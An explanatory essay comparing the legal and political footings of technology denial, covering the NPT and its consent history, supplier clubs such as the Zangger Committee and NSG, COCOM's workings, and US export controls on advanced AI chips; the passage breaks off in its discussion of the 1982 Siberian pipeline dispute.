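# Supplier clubs and consensual treaties as the basis of technology denial, from the NPT and COCOM to AI chip controls

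## What is technology denial, and on what footing can it rest?

Technology denial means withholding goods, knowledge or services from a state or user to keep a capability from them. During the Cold War the United States and its allies coordinated an embargo on strategic exports to the Soviet bloc through COCOM, the Coordinating Committee on Multilateral Export Controls, which they dissolved in 1994. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, attaches conditions to nuclear trade with states that have no nuclear weapons. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI processors, mainly to limit the computing power available to companies based in China.

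These cases differ in who agreed to what. Non-nuclear states accepted limits on themselves when they joined the NPT, some of them under pressure. The Soviet Union had no part in COCOM, and China has none in writing American chip rules. This difference may affect whether those denied a technology have reason to accept the denial, and how long suppliers can sustain it. In practice, all these arrangements depend on national export licences.

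### How an export control works

An export control requires government permission for certain sales abroad. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, distinguishes export controls, which traditionally apply to all recipients and serve common security aims, from trade sanctions, which single out one state or user to change its behaviour. In recent years governments have blurred this distinction.

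The process starts with a control list of items that need an export licence. An exporter checks the product against the list. In the United States, according to the International Trade Administration, most commercial products that are not on the Commerce Control List need no licence, but the destination, the buyer or the intended use can still trigger the requirement. The National Law Review explains that a licence application describes the item, the buyer and its owners, and how the buyer intends to use the goods, often with a signed certificate to support the stated use.

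Applications for American licences to export dual-use items go to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export rules. *Part 750*, its regulation on licence processing, gives BIS nine days to approve the application, announce that it intends to refuse, send the application back or refer it to other departments. Defense, Energy and State then have 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and a department that misses the deadline counts as having no objection. Disagreements can go through three interagency bodies in turn, and a department head who still dissents after the third can appeal to the President. The government must settle each case or send it to the President within 90 days, not counting time spent checking the buyer or waiting for assurances from a foreign government. An applicant facing refusal receives the reasons in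 writing, has 20 days to answer them, and can appeal once the refusal is final.

Officials rarely review a license application from a neutral starting point, because a published policy sets whether they should lean toward approval or denial. In January 2026 BIS moved some advanced chips from a "presumption of denial" to case-by-case review for exporters that meet certain security, testing and production criteria, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. The change made approval more likely for those exporters, although the chips stayed on the control list and the application form stayed the same.

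A licence covers only the item, use and parties named in it, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can revoke it without notice. BIS also checks on some buyers abroad, and its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 records 1,840 checks in 73 countries, all but 54 of them after shipment. Officials at the departments that review licence applications with BIS told GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, that BIS had sometimes removed agreed licence conditions without consulting them. BIS replied that the conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms.

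Everyone with a vote in this procedure works for the exporting government, though the foreign buyer supplies information and the buyer's government may have to give a promise.

### Why refusing a dual-use item is costly

A government that refuses to sell a precision machine tool, unlike one that refuses to sell a missile, may be stopping a car factory. The machine tool is a dual-use item, meaning a good or technology with both civilian and military uses, and most trade in such items is harmless. The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026) puts authorised dual-use trade in 2024 at €77.6 billion, or 3% of all goods exported from the EU. Member states refused 487 transactions, worth €0.2 billion. China was the largest destination under individual and general licences, accounting for a quarter of their value.

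Refusals are therefore rare, though the figures probably understate how much trade the controls prevent, since exporters seldom apply for licences they expect to be refused. All applicants face delays. BIS took an average of 62 days to process about 30,500 applications in 2025. In fiscal 2023 it handled nearly 38,000 in an average of 38 days and approved 85% of them, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. The article also cites industry data that chip licences for allies such as Canada and Japan took 76 days in the first half of 2025.

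The denied state can also retaliate. China has restricted exports of critical minerals in response to American technology controls and tariffs. According to SIPRI, these restrictions have disrupted civilian and military supply chains.

Leaving dual-use goods uncontrolled also carries risks. Before 1991 the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), a club of governments whose countries export nuclear goods, listed only items made for nuclear use. Iraq, an NPT member, bought ordinary industrial equipment that was not listed and used it to build the listed items itself. In response, the suppliers added a second list in 1992 for dual-use goods. The NSG says that before adding an item to this list, its members consider whether would-be weapon makers have sought it and whether control is feasible, which depends partly on how many countries make it. The main practical reason for suppliers to act together is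 that a state that refuses to sell what five others will supply loses the business and prevents nothing.

### Four footings

A state can deny technology without any foreign government's agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* describes the American legal basis, a 2018 statute that gives the President broad authority over dual-use exports and, unlike its predecessors, has no expiry date. The weakness of acting alone is that foreign companies may sell the same goods. Washington has tried to prevent this with extraterritorial controls, which apply its export rules to goods or companies outside its territory. But BIS told Congress that allied rules still differ from its own, above all on equipment for making chips.

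Suppliers can instead form a club, an arrangement on what they will sell and to whom. Those denied are not parties to it. The club mainly protects its members from undercutting, where one supplier sells a buyer what another has just refused it. NSG governments notify each other when they refuse a dual-use sale, and the others agree to consult the refusing government before approving the same transaction.

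In a consensual treaty, the states that forgo the technology also sign. Under the NPT, these states accept safeguards, which are the accounting and inspections the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The treaty also promises them access to civilian nuclear technology.

The UN Security Council can also impose export controls on states that have signed no export control agreement. *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, passed under the chapter of the UN Charter that deals with threats to peace, requires every state to control exports of materials related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and to punish violators. Its chief concern was terrorists and other non-state actors, but Chatham House, a London policy institute, notes that the duty to keep domestic controls is not limited to them. The WTO's *United Nations Security Council resolutions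 and export controls* adds that the duty applies whatever treaties a state has joined, but comes with no prescribed control list. Consent played a small part in the resolution, which the United States set out to negotiate among the Council's five permanent members. SIPRI's *Appendix 11A*, on the resolution's origins, records "some consternation" among the rest of the UN, which got an open meeting six days before adoption. Monitoring is also light. According to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), 185 states had filed a first report on their measures by March 2026, but the committee that receives the reports does not use them to grade compliance, and the United States and Russia disagree over how much freedom its experts should have.

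Arrangements often rest on more than one of these footings, so it is more accurate to ask how far each depends on consent than to assign it to a single category. The NPT forbids its members to supply equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making weapon-usable material to a non-nuclear state unless safeguards cover the material, but it does not define the phrase. Fifteen actual or potential suppliers met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974 to settle what it meant. They became the Zangger Committee, named after its Swiss chairman, and their list is a supplier club's interpretation of a treaty clause. COCOM was also a supplier club, but it had no such treaty behind it.

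### What "binding" means

A treaty binds states in international law, so a government that breaks one commits a legal wrong against the other parties and can lawfully leave only on the treaty's own terms. Supplier clubs rest on political commitments instead. The Zangger Committee says its rules "have no status in international law", in an account reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Each government declared in a note to the others that it would apply the rules through its own legislation, and most then sent identical letters to the IAEA, which published the Committee's list in September 1974. The NSG avoids the word "member" for this reason and speaks of "participating governments". The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, states in its *About Us* that the decision to approve or refuse any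 sale is the "sole responsibility" of each state.

Club rules gain legal force once a government writes the club's list into national law. A company that ignores the list then faces fines, and its managers may face prison. The effect is stronger in the EU, where a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states takes its list from the clubs. The rules bind governments less tightly. If one approves a sale its partners dislike, it has broken a promise, and they can complain or retaliate, but they have no treaty obligation to invoke.

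### Five questions

Five questions bring out how these arrangements differ:

1. Did the denied states agree? A signature is evidence of consent, but so is the pressure that preceded it evidence against.
2. What do they get in return? It might be civilian technology, trade or a security promise. It might be nothing.
3. Who checks compliance? The inspectors may answer to an international agency or to the government that imposed the denial.
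4. How do suppliers decide? Under consensus one member can block a new list entry, while a government acting alone can change its rules in a day.
5. How can a state leave? The answer may differ for a supplier that wants to sell again and for a denied state that wants to be free of the restriction.

### A centrifuge valve and an AI chip

Suppose an American company wants to sell a valve for a gas-centrifuge plant to a customer in a non-nuclear state that belongs to the NPT. Such a plant spins uranium gas to concentrate the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. It can produce reactor fuel or, if it runs for longer, material for a bomb.

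The buyer's state first consented long before the sale, when it joined the NPT and accepted IAEA safeguards on its nuclear material. The suppliers agreed next, adding valves of this kind to the Zangger Committee's list in 2008 by consensus among governments that may or may not have included the buyer's. For the sale itself, the buyer's government must formally assure Washington that the use is peaceful and that it will not pass the valve to a third country without American consent. The United States makes the final decision, without a vote of the NSG. The Commerce Department handles only the dual-use list, so a part made for a centrifuge goes to another agency; the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* names the Commission and the Energy Department as the other agencies that carry out the NSG's rules. Under a principle the NSG adopted in 1994, the exporting government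 must still satisfy itself that the sale will not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons, and it may refuse a buyer even if the buyer's state is a treaty member in good standing. After delivery, IAEA inspectors check the material that passes through the plant.

The buyer's state has thus consented to inspection and to the general rule, but not to every entry on the list or to the discretion the seller's government keeps.

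Now suppose the product is a batch of advanced AI chips and the customer is a Malaysian company with a data centre near Kuala Lumpur. Until November 2026 the sale might have needed no licence, but it now needs one under a rule that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) summarises. The rule took effect on publication, on 19 November, and is open for public comment for 60 days from that date. It covers Malaysia and four other countries because BIS sees a risk that chips sent there will end up in China, and it exempts qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States. Malaysia's inclusion is not based on a treaty or club decision.

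The exporter applies for a licence, and BIS decides with the other departments. Malaysia's government has no formal say. Washington may ask it for assurances about how the chips will be used and may refuse the licence if it gets none. American officials may also want to inspect the buyer beforehand, and if Malaysia prevents the visit, BIS takes that into account.

American permission may be needed again after the chips reach Malaysia. If the data centre later rents computing power above a set threshold to companies headquartered in China, that change of use needs its own licence, even if whoever holds the chips had no part in the original sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the purpose as stopping users from getting round existing restrictions through remote access to data centres in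 third countries. Chinese companies are the main target, but China has no part in any step of this process.

The two buyers' states also differ in what they can do if they object. The NPT member can complain at the treaty's review conferences or, at the extreme, withdraw and lose its claim to supply. Malaysia has no such treaty to withdraw from, but it can protest, bargain with Washington or look for chips from another maker.

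## What did non-nuclear states agree to in the NPT?

The NPT divides its parties into two classes with different duties. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Every other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has tested a bomb since.

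### The terms

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), forbids the five nuclear powers in Article I to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help a non-nuclear state make them. In Article II, the non-nuclear states promise not to make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them. The ban extends to "other nuclear explosive devices", so a non-nuclear member cannot test a device and call it a civilian experiment. As partial compensation, Article V promised these members the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, if they ever proved useful, at a price that excluded research costs.

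Article III requires each non-nuclear state to accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Its second paragraph bars every party from supplying nuclear material or specially designed equipment to a non-nuclear state unless safeguards cover the material. The Zangger Committee interprets this rule in its list of controlled goods. Technology denial is therefore part of the treaty itself, because a non-nuclear state that joins agrees that other members must refuse it certain goods if the material involved is not under safeguards.

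Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, within the limits of Articles I and II. All parties also undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. This wording is too general to oblige a supplier to approve any particular sale, so the extent of suppliers' obligations has remained open to dispute.

Article VI commits every party, including the five nuclear-weapon states, to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general disarmament, but it sets no deadline. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that states must bring such negotiations to a conclusion as well as hold them, though its advisory opinions are not binding.

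Article X allows a state to leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state must tell the other parties and the UN Security Council what those events are, but it does not need anyone's agreement. The article also provided for a conference after 25 years, at which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

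Amending the treaty is much harder than leaving it. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear powers and every party on the IAEA's board. Any one of the five can therefore block adding a deadline to Article VI.

### How consent becomes a right to inspect

Inspectors get their rights in a country from its safeguards agreement with the IAEA, not from the NPT itself. A state that joins the treaty must begin negotiating this agreement no later than the day it deposits its accession, and the agreement must take effect within 18 months. The state declares its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it, and inspectors compare the accounts with what they find on site. If the IAEA's board concludes that the state has broken the agreement, the board can report the case to the Security Council.

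The treaty also limits safeguards, which may serve only to verify that nobody is diverting nuclear material to explosives and must not hamper a country's economic development or its nuclear trade. According to *When is it legitimate to abandon the NPT* (Pretorius and Sauer, 2022), non-nuclear governments wanted such limits because they feared that foreigners would use inspections for industrial espionage. Article III does not require the five nuclear powers to open their own plants to inspectors.

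### What non-nuclear states won before signing

The United States and the Soviet Union settled an important part of the treaty between themselves. Washington had been planning a nuclear-armed force that NATO allies would run together, and Moscow feared that this force would bring West Germany closer to a bomb. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) describes how the two governments reached an understanding on NATO nuclear sharing between 1964 and 1966, which opened the way to the NPT.

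A treaty that banned the bomb for most states and left it with five was difficult to defend, and non-nuclear governments, whose signatures the treaty still needed, used this to obtain concessions. They pressed for Article IV because they worried that the export and inspection rules would leave them dependent on the nuclear powers for civilian technology. Article VI offered them a path out of the unequal arrangement. Hunt's *The Nuclear Club*, a history of the treaty, presents this as an exchange in which the five gained legal recognition and, in return, promised to work to reduce and ultimately eliminate their arsenals.

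The clauses on withdrawal and duration were meant to keep pressure on the nuclear powers to disarm. Pretorius and Sauer cite the lawyer Tom Coppen, who argues that negotiators saw the right to leave as a way to hold those powers to their disarmament promise. The United States conceded that non-nuclear states had reason to want an exit if the treaty's wider purposes, including disarmament, went unmet. Non-nuclear states could also refuse to renew the treaty when its 25-year term ended. Article VIII provided for a review conference after five years, and for more if a majority wanted them.

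These changes were real, but they did not satisfy everyone. Pretorius and Sauer note that a quarter of the UN's members voted against the treaty or abstained when it came before the General Assembly in 1968.

### The extension of 1995

The treaty's 25-year term ran out in 1995. Non-nuclear states could have insisted on a series of fixed periods and demanded progress on disarmament before each renewal. Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries, strongly opposed an indefinite extension because it would remove this leverage.

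The nuclear powers lobbied for months before the conference. South Africa had only recently joined the treaty, but it mattered because of its standing with the non-aligned countries. Until about two weeks before the conference, its diplomats were drafting a position favouring a limited extension. The United States raised the matter through a joint commission led by Vice-President Al Gore and his South African counterpart, Thabo Mbeki. South Africa then backed indefinite extension in exchange for a package of commitments.

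On 11 May 1995 the conference extended the treaty indefinitely by consensus. The package also included a promise to conclude a ban on nuclear tests by 1996, a plan for a convention against producing nuclear material for weapons, a stronger review process, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear arsenals. The conference also passed a resolution in favour of a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Only the extension was legally binding, though Jayantha Dhanapala, who chaired the conference, has described it as indefinite but conditional.

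How much of this was coercion is disputed. Pretorius and Sauer call the American campaign coercive, drawing on research by the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons. In H-Diplo's *Roundtable 15-35* (2024), a discussion of Gibbons's later book, one reviewer suggests that she plays down American coercion, especially in 1995. Either way, the procedure was lawful, because every member had accepted in advance that a majority could decide. But the non-nuclear states gave up their only fixed date for renegotiation in return for unenforceable promises.

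### How free was the consent?

Some scholars explain the treaty's wide membership as a grand bargain, which states joined because the terms suited them. Others see the treaty as a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everyone else. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) combine the two views in a game-theoretic model, a mathematical model in which each state's best choice depends on what others do.

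In Coe and Vaynman's model, most states prefer a world where no new state gets the bomb to one where many do, and they will go without it if they expect their rivals to do the same. A few states want the bomb regardless, and someone has to stop them so that the others stay confident that their rivals will go without. Stopping them is a burden, and a superpower that did it alone would risk the other taking advantage. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore had to act together, and they could manage this only because there were few states to coerce. Coe and Vaynman support the argument with documents from the negotiations and data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply.

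In *Article Review Forum 68*, a collection of reviews (Maddux and Macdonald 2017), the political scientist Julia Macdonald is convinced by Coe and Vaynman's argument that the superpowers colluded. The historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes their account of the superpowers' motives, but his objection does not undermine the claim of collusion. Coe and Vaynman trace the collusion to the trouble that newly nuclear allies such as France and China had caused. Nuti gives more weight to Soviet fears about West Germany and to the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike the United States, which made both sides want stability.

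If Coe and Vaynman are right, most non-nuclear states signed the NPT willingly, but their consent depended partly on expecting the superpowers to coerce the few that were unwilling.

The historical record of this pressure does not fit the model neatly. *The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney 2020) uses declassified documents to trace how Italy, Japan and South Korea came to ratify the treaty. In January 1969 President Nixon told his National Security Council not to do any "arm twisting" over the treaty, and a written order to the same effect followed a week later. His adviser Henry Kissinger secretly let Japan know that Washington did not want it to ratify, so that China would remain unsure of Japan's nuclear intentions.

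American policy changed after India, which had not signed the NPT, exploded a nuclear device in May 1974 and called it peaceful. Canada, a major nuclear exporter, reconsidered its policy too. Both governments set out to get the holdouts to join the treaty. According to O'Mahoney, the Americans led Italy and Japan to believe that their supplies of nuclear fuel and technology depended on ratification. Canada made ratification an explicit condition of selling uranium to Italy and reactors to South Korea.

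### South Korea, 1975

South Korea had signed but not ratified the NPT when American troop withdrawals prompted President Park Chung-hee to begin exploring nuclear weapons in the early 1970s. Washington is usually credited with stopping him. According to the Korea Economic Institute (2026), the United States used its technical cooperation as leverage, the two countries signed a revised nuclear agreement in 1974, and South Korea joined the treaty in 1975.

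Archival work by the historian Se Young Jang has changed this picture. In *Bringing Seoul into the Non-Proliferation Regime*, Jang (2017) found that the South Korean government had agreed to ratify by early March 1975, before American pressure became significant, and that the decisive pressure came from Canada. O'Mahoney's notes list a State Department telegram of 24 January 1975 titled "Canadian Pressure for ROK Ratification of NPT". The main evidence they list for American influence is a Senate resolution connected with loans for a South Korean reactor. But the resolution dates from 7 March, which left little or no time for it to affect a decision that Jang places no later than early March.

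Canada's pressure on South Korea is hard to reconcile with any theory in which only the superpowers enforce the treaty, since Canada was neither a superpower nor a nuclear-armed state. But South Korea's consent was no freer because the pressure came from Canada. Canada threatened to withhold goods it had no obligation to sell, so Seoul could in principle have refused and looked for another supplier, though this was becoming harder as the United States and Canada both tightened their terms.

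The pressure on West Germany was more serious because it involved the country's defence. Franz Josef Strauss, a leading conservative politician, called the NPT a "new Versailles of cosmic dimensions", as quoted in the journal American Affairs. Gerzhoy, in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that American security guarantees were not enough to restrain Bonn and that Washington also had to threaten to abandon it militarily. Even so, West Germany obtained concessions in return for accepting the treaty, and the wording left it some loopholes.

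### Those who refused and those who came later

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and all three built nuclear weapons. Scheinman (2021) attributes their choice mainly to security, since Pakistan and Israel had fought several wars with their neighbours and India wanted to counterbalance China. A determined state could therefore stay out, although it lost access to much of the world's nuclear trade for a time.

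India later regained part of that access. In 2005 the United States agreed to supply it with civilian nuclear technology, although India remained outside the treaty. Pretorius and Sauer consider this deal a violation of Article III. That is debatable, because the export paragraph can be read as requiring safeguards only on the material involved in a sale, not on everything the buyer has. The political damage is clearer, since a country that had refused the treaty's bargain received one of its main benefits while keeping its weapons.

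Many states joined the NPT around the end of the Cold War, including South Africa, which had dismantled its bombs and acceded in 1991. Joining after two decades is better evidence of consent than signing in 1968, because governments could by then see how the treaty worked in practice. But they could also see the disadvantages of staying out, so it is hard to tell whether they joined because they approved of the treaty or because they wanted to avoid those disadvantages.

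South Korea, for example, joined the NPT under pressure but has since come to support it. Its foreign minister, Cho (2026), writes that abandoning the treaty would mean "becoming another North Korea". He cites his country's record under the treaty as a reason to trust it as a nuclear partner, which suggests that South Korea now values membership for the benefits to its reputation and exports as well as its security.

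### Have the nuclear powers kept their side?

The most persistent complaint about the NPT is that the five nuclear-weapon states have not honoured Article VI. In 2000 Lloyd Axworthy, then Canada's foreign minister, described the bargain as a promise not to acquire nuclear weapons in exchange for a commitment by those who have them "to eventually give them up" (Carnegie Endowment, 2000). Most non-nuclear states read the article this way, but the nuclear powers can answer that they promised only to negotiate.

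The nuclear powers' record gives some support to both sides. The number of nuclear weapons has fallen far since the Cold War, but Pretorius and Sauer point out that reductions in deployed weapons have nearly stopped since 2010. The United States and Russia have ended important arms control treaties, and the nuclear powers are modernising their arsenals. Treaty members agreed on 13 disarmament steps at the 2000 review conference and 64 at the 2010 conference, but the nuclear powers left many of them undone. They sometimes questioned the commitments afterwards or said the world was not yet safe enough for disarmament.

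Frustrated governments negotiated a separate treaty outside the NPT, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for every state that joins. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it. The nuclear powers did not take part in the talks, and the United States, Britain and France said they would never sign.

Pretorius and Sauer conclude that non-nuclear states would now be justified in leaving the NPT. They judge withdrawal by three standards of legitimacy: legality, shared values and the members' consent. A state can legally withdraw under Article X. It might also claim a material breach, the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, although the nuclear powers would deny this. As for values, the members agreed to an inequality that was supposed to be temporary. It has become permanent, and by staying they consent to it. A large group of states with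 clean safeguards records could leave together, stay bound by the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, and blame the nuclear powers.

Defenders of the NPT reply that leaving would give up the non-nuclear states' main legal leverage over the five nuclear powers. Sergio Duarte, a former UN disarmament chief, has made this argument and warned that an exit could lead more countries to seek the bomb. Pretorius and Sauer answer that this loss must be weighed against the legitimacy that continued membership gives the nuclear powers' arsenals. They expect most non-nuclear states to remain without the bomb after leaving, and argue that safeguards could continue under the 2017 treaty or another agreement.

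Pretorius and Sauer's case is weakest in its prediction of what other states would do. Coe and Vaynman argue that a state holds back from building nuclear weapons partly because it expects someone to stop its rivals from building them. The nuclear powers have done much of this enforcement, and they reject the 2017 ban treaty that would replace the NPT. Non-nuclear governments also seem worried about what others would do without the NPT. Many of those that supported the ban took care to reaffirm the NPT at the same time, and Pretorius and Sauer acknowledge that few officials favour withdrawal.

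### North Korea, Iran and the 2026 conference

North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the NPT. In 2003 it accused the United States of threatening it with nuclear war and the IAEA of bias. It assured the Security Council that it would not build nuclear weapons, but then built them. The United States has since proposed penalties for withdrawal, including cuts in nuclear supplies, the return of equipment that the state bought as a member, and Security Council sanctions. The legal scholar Richard Falk and the peace campaigner David Krieger object that such penalties would deny states their right to withdraw under Article X.

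Iran remains in the treaty, and its case has strained the members more than North Korea's departure did. The IAEA's board found that Iran had not complied with its safeguards agreement. The United States and Israel, both nuclear-armed, attacked Iranian nuclear facilities that were under safeguards. Iran still took part in the 2026 Review Conference, and the Non-Aligned Movement nominated it as one of the conference's 35 vice-presidents over American objections.

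That conference ended in New York on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), a major obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told the association that the American delegation insisted on naming Iran. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the drafters had removed an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its facilities. The conference president, Vietnam's ambassador Do Hung Viet, saw no consensus and did not put the eight-page draft forward.

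Issues other than disarmament were the immediate cause of all three failed review conferences. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, an idea dating from the 1995 package. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) concludes that review conferences should not focus on regional disputes, although they cannot ignore them.

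Governments disagree about how much the latest failure matters. Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", while the news agency RIA Novosti (2026) reports that Russia's foreign ministry does not regard it as a tragedy. Members keep their legal obligations whether or not a review conference agrees on a text, and delegations in New York expressed general support for the treaty. But in 1995 non-nuclear states gave up the power to let the treaty expire, and these conferences are now their main chance to get new commitments from the five. They have got none there since 2010. *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) found members still divided in November over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful use.

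## How did COCOM keep its members in line, and why did it end?

Unlike the NPT, COCOM probably never had a published text. Its founders seem to have made only a "gentlemen's agreement" in November 1949 to follow licensing rules that they would adopt unanimously, according to the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (1979), in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*. They kept its work secret, partly because several European governments doubted that the embargo was legal. West German officials told the Office that COCOM would probably collapse if national parliaments had to ratify it, because governments would then have to defend the embargo in public.

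COCOM began work in Paris on 1 January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. By 1953 it included Japan and most of NATO, and by 1989 it had 17 members. It targeted the Soviet Union and its European allies, as well as China, none of which had a seat on the committee or could appeal its decisions.

### Lists and vetoes

Mid-level diplomats and technical specialists ran COCOM day to day. A senior group meant to set broad policy soon stopped meeting, and by 1983 members were discussing the headquarters' shortage of staff, space and equipment.

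The delegates maintained one list for munitions, one for nuclear materials and equipment, and one for industrial goods. Most disputes concerned the industrial list, which covered dual-use items such as computers, jet engines and machine tools. It had three grades. Members agreed not to sell top-grade goods to a communist country without COCOM's permission. They could sell middle-grade goods up to a fixed quantity. The lowest grade needed no permission, but the seller's government had to monitor how the buyer used the goods and report the sale. Using published national lists and interviews, the researchers Richard Cupitt and John McIntyre estimated that the embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, then shrank to 118 by July 1958.

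Every COCOM decision had to be unanimous. The CIA's *COCOM Book Cable* (2008), a briefing from the early 1980s that the agency later released, describes this rule as a strength while members agreed and as a "unilateral veto" when their interests diverged. The rule also made the control list hard to shorten, since one member's objection kept an item on it. The US National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* (1987) warned that the other members might then claim to support the control but enforce it laxly.

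### One request for an exception

Suppose that in 1977 a French company wants to sell a computer to a Soviet ministry for civilian use. The model is in the top grade of the industrial list and contains American components.

The French company applies to its government. If the government supports the sale, its delegation asks COCOM for an exception, and the delegates discuss the request at their weekly meeting. Each delegation consults its government. Smaller governments without enough technical staff may ask their industry for advice, so the French company's competitors may help assess the sale, though they don't see the confidential details.

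In Washington, the State Department takes the request to a working group of officials from Defense, Commerce, Energy and the Treasury, advised by the CIA. They consider the machine's specifications, the buyer, the intended use and whether the Soviet Union could get an equivalent elsewhere. If they disagree, more senior officials decide. COCOM's rules call for an answer within 18 days. If none comes, the deadline is extended by two weeks, and after that France can extend it a week at a time. The United States missed these deadlines more often than any other member. GAO examined 76 requests from 1977 and found that the American delegation often could not explain the delay and that some officials in Washington did not know the deadlines existed.

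Suppose a French company wants to sell a computer with American components to a Soviet ministry. If every COCOM member agrees, France can issue the licence, perhaps on condition that the company supplies a less powerful model. If one member objects, France can drop the request or invoke its national interest and allow the sale anyway. Governments had overridden objections this way only about 12 times in 30 years, a State Department official told the Office of Technology Assessment. They more often avoided a refusal by never submitting the case. Even with COCOM's approval, the French company needs a separate American licence to re-export the components. The Soviet ministry only has to sign a statement of how it will use the computer.

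COCOM considered 1,087 requests for exceptions in 1977 and rejected 31. The United States objected in 30 of those 31 cases. American exporters received about half of the exceptions that COCOM approved in the 1970s, many of them for computers. Europeans suspected that Washington was blocking their sales to help its own companies, but the National Academies panel looked for evidence on its visits to Europe and Asia and found none.

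### What held the members together

In COCOM's first years, members reached unanimous decisions easily because the allies depended on the United States. The economist Chad Bown (2023) points out that Europe and Japan were still recovering from the war and relied on American money. In 1949, American aid to Western Europe was almost $6.3 billion, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion.

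The Battle Act of 1951 explicitly provided for ending American aid to countries that sold embargoed goods to communist states. No president ever did so. The law allowed aid to continue if ending it would clearly harm American security, and Washington approved some COCOM exceptions partly to give presidents grounds for claiming such harm. The Office of Technology Assessment could not tell whether the law had deterred sales or whether American leaders had avoided a confrontation. Aid cannot explain why COCOM lasted until 1994, because by 1955 Western Europe's trade with the East was already worth more than the aid.

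American technology gave the United States more lasting leverage. Much French technology was American in origin, and companies needed American permission to re-export it. When the United States and Britain objected in COCOM to a West German plan to build a nuclear power station in Kaliningrad, the West German government feared losing the enriched uranium it bought from the United States. West Germany abandoned the project in 1976, officially because it could not agree with the Soviet Union on supplying electricity to West Berlin.

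Sweden and Switzerland made some of the listed goods but stayed out of COCOM to protect their neutrality. Washington struck side deals with them, and later with Austria, Finland and South Korea, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025). American law offered such countries the same easier licensing as COCOM members if they adopted equivalent controls. None of the agreements reached by early 1987 came close to meeting all of Washington's terms. By then, the European neutrals had agreed to control some goods from COCOM countries, but in most cases not the goods they made themselves.

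A shared adversary probably did the most to keep COCOM's members in line. Nearly all of them belonged to military alliances against the Soviet Union, and at most 10% of their trade was with the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. French and West German officials had many complaints about COCOM in 1979, but none questioned the need to keep weapons from the Soviet bloc.

COCOM's members shared an enemy but disagreed about how many goods to embargo. In *Economic Containment* (1992), his history of COCOM, the political scientist Michael Mastanduno says it worked reasonably well in the 1960s because Washington had accepted its allies' preference for a narrow embargo on militarily important goods. Discipline weakened in the 1970s, when the United States began asking for many exceptions and the other members followed. Lisa Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), a study of how governments recruit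 partners for sanctions, helps explain this by arguing that partners are more likely to join when the leading state makes its commitment credible, for instance by accepting costs itself.

### Britain and the China list, 1957

During the Korean War, COCOM's members created a separate committee to control trade with China and North Korea more strictly than trade with the Soviet Union. Britain wanted more trade with China and argued after the war that the difference no longer made sense, but the United States disagreed. In May 1957 Britain announced that it would apply the Soviet list to China, and other members soon did the same. The separate committee stopped work that year, although the United States kept its own embargo on China until 1971.

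The United States could not stop Britain from acting alone, because COCOM's decisions were not binding. But Britain had rejected only the additional restrictions on China and continued to apply the common list, so the break did not threaten the embargo on the Soviet Union.

### The gas pipeline, 1982

In the early 1980s Western European companies had contracts to supply equipment for a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. After Poland's government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan banned American companies from supplying the project. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that used American technology under licence. COCOM had not agreed to embargo this equipment.

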